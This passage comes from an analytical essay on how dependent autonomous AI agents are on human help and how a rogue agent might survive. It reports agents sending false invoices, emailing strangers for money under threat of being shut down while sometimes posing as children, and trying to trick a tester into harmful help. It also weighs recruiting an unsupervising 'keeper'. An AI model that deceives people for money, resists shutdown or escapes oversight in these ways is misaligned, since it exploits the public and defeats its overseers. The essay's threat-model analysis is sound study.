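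The dependence may instead shrink with each generation of models. Tekofsky writes that the Village's agents needed less and less help during 2025. Early models often got stuck or distracted within minutes or hours, while later ones stayed on task longer and told the truth more often. The Pokémon runs and the newer replication tests also suggest that dependence is shrinking. Some of the Village's trend may come from changes AI Digest made to its agents' guidance and tools, and staff giving less help isn't proof that agents needed less. Still, better models probably explain at least some of the trend.

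The difficulty is that the kinds of help don't shrink together. An agent lasts only until the first need that it can't meet:

lifetime = min(T_money, T_accounts, T_repair, T_beliefs, T_aims)

Each T is how long the agent could run before that need stopped it. Suppose an agent has enough credit for 30 days, its accounts and software would last 60, and it would lose its aims after 40, but it would talk itself into giving up after 5. It lasts 5 days. With a new model that resists false beliefs ten times as long, it lasts 30 days, not 50, because the credit runs out. Thinking even more clearly would keep it running longer only if that also helped it earn money.

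This seems to be roughly what happened in the Village. The agents got better at avoiding and correcting the kinds of mistakes staff had been stepping in to fix, while AI Digest's bill grew as it added agents and hours. Such a trend could also break suddenly. If lack of money is the only thing stopping an agent, a model that can earn $30 a day might go from lasting a month to lasting until something else fails. It would therefore be a mistake to predict a date by extending a smooth line through the intervention counts.

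Operators can object that both readings understate what agents can do, because much of the help was a precaution. In some cases there is good evidence for this. Later versions of Claudius bought goods themselves, and Anthropic's coding data also supports the objection. A cautious operator may never find out that an agent no longer needs a particular form of help.

The objection is much stronger for purchases and emails than for survival. AI Digest paid for the Village's servers, but not because a safety rule stopped agents who were ready to pay. OpenLife's designers had removed instructions that might have held the agents back and made survival the agents' concern, yet sami earned only $50. The models' own training may have ruled out dishonest ways of making money, but those don't guarantee income either. The Bottleneck Labs agent sent strangers false invoices and earned nothing. A rogue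 agent would have more options than sami did, but it would probably also have more accounts suspended.

On the most unsettling reading, agents need people, but this is not much of a barrier because agents have already found willing helpers. A volunteer hosted the Village's event in Dolores Park, Luna hired staff, and Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 in Bitcoin. At sami's rate, that gift would last more than four and a half years.

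Most agents can't expect such a patron. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that email strangers to ask for $20, warn that they will otherwise be shut down, and sometimes pretend to be children. An agent with sami's costs would need 45 such gifts a month. Sami offered a $5 collection of essays, and would have had to sell six a day to cover its costs. Begging emails take little effort to send, but they get accounts suspended, and their novelty wears off, as happened with the Village's second fundraiser. The company that runs the agents in Tangermann's article could also choose not to shut them down.

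An agent may not need willing helpers if it can trick people into helping. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests an agent tried to trick a person into helping it with something harmful. An attempt in the lab is weak evidence that such tricks would work outside it, where the victim may get suspicious and tell somebody. Still, a survey of who would knowingly help a rogue agent would underestimate the help the agent could get.

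The helpers in the public deployments mostly knew about the project, trusted its operator or were on its payroll. An agent without such backing would find it harder to recruit people, but it would need far fewer of them than the Village or the shop did. One person willing to pay $30 a day and put their name on the accounts could solve most of the problems that defeated sami.

That person would be a keeper, so the agent would still have a human behind it. Authorities could look for the person, and the person could stop paying. But a keeper who provides the money and accounts doesn't have to supervise the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator came close to this arrangement by supplying the agent's machine and accounts and then leaving it largely alone.
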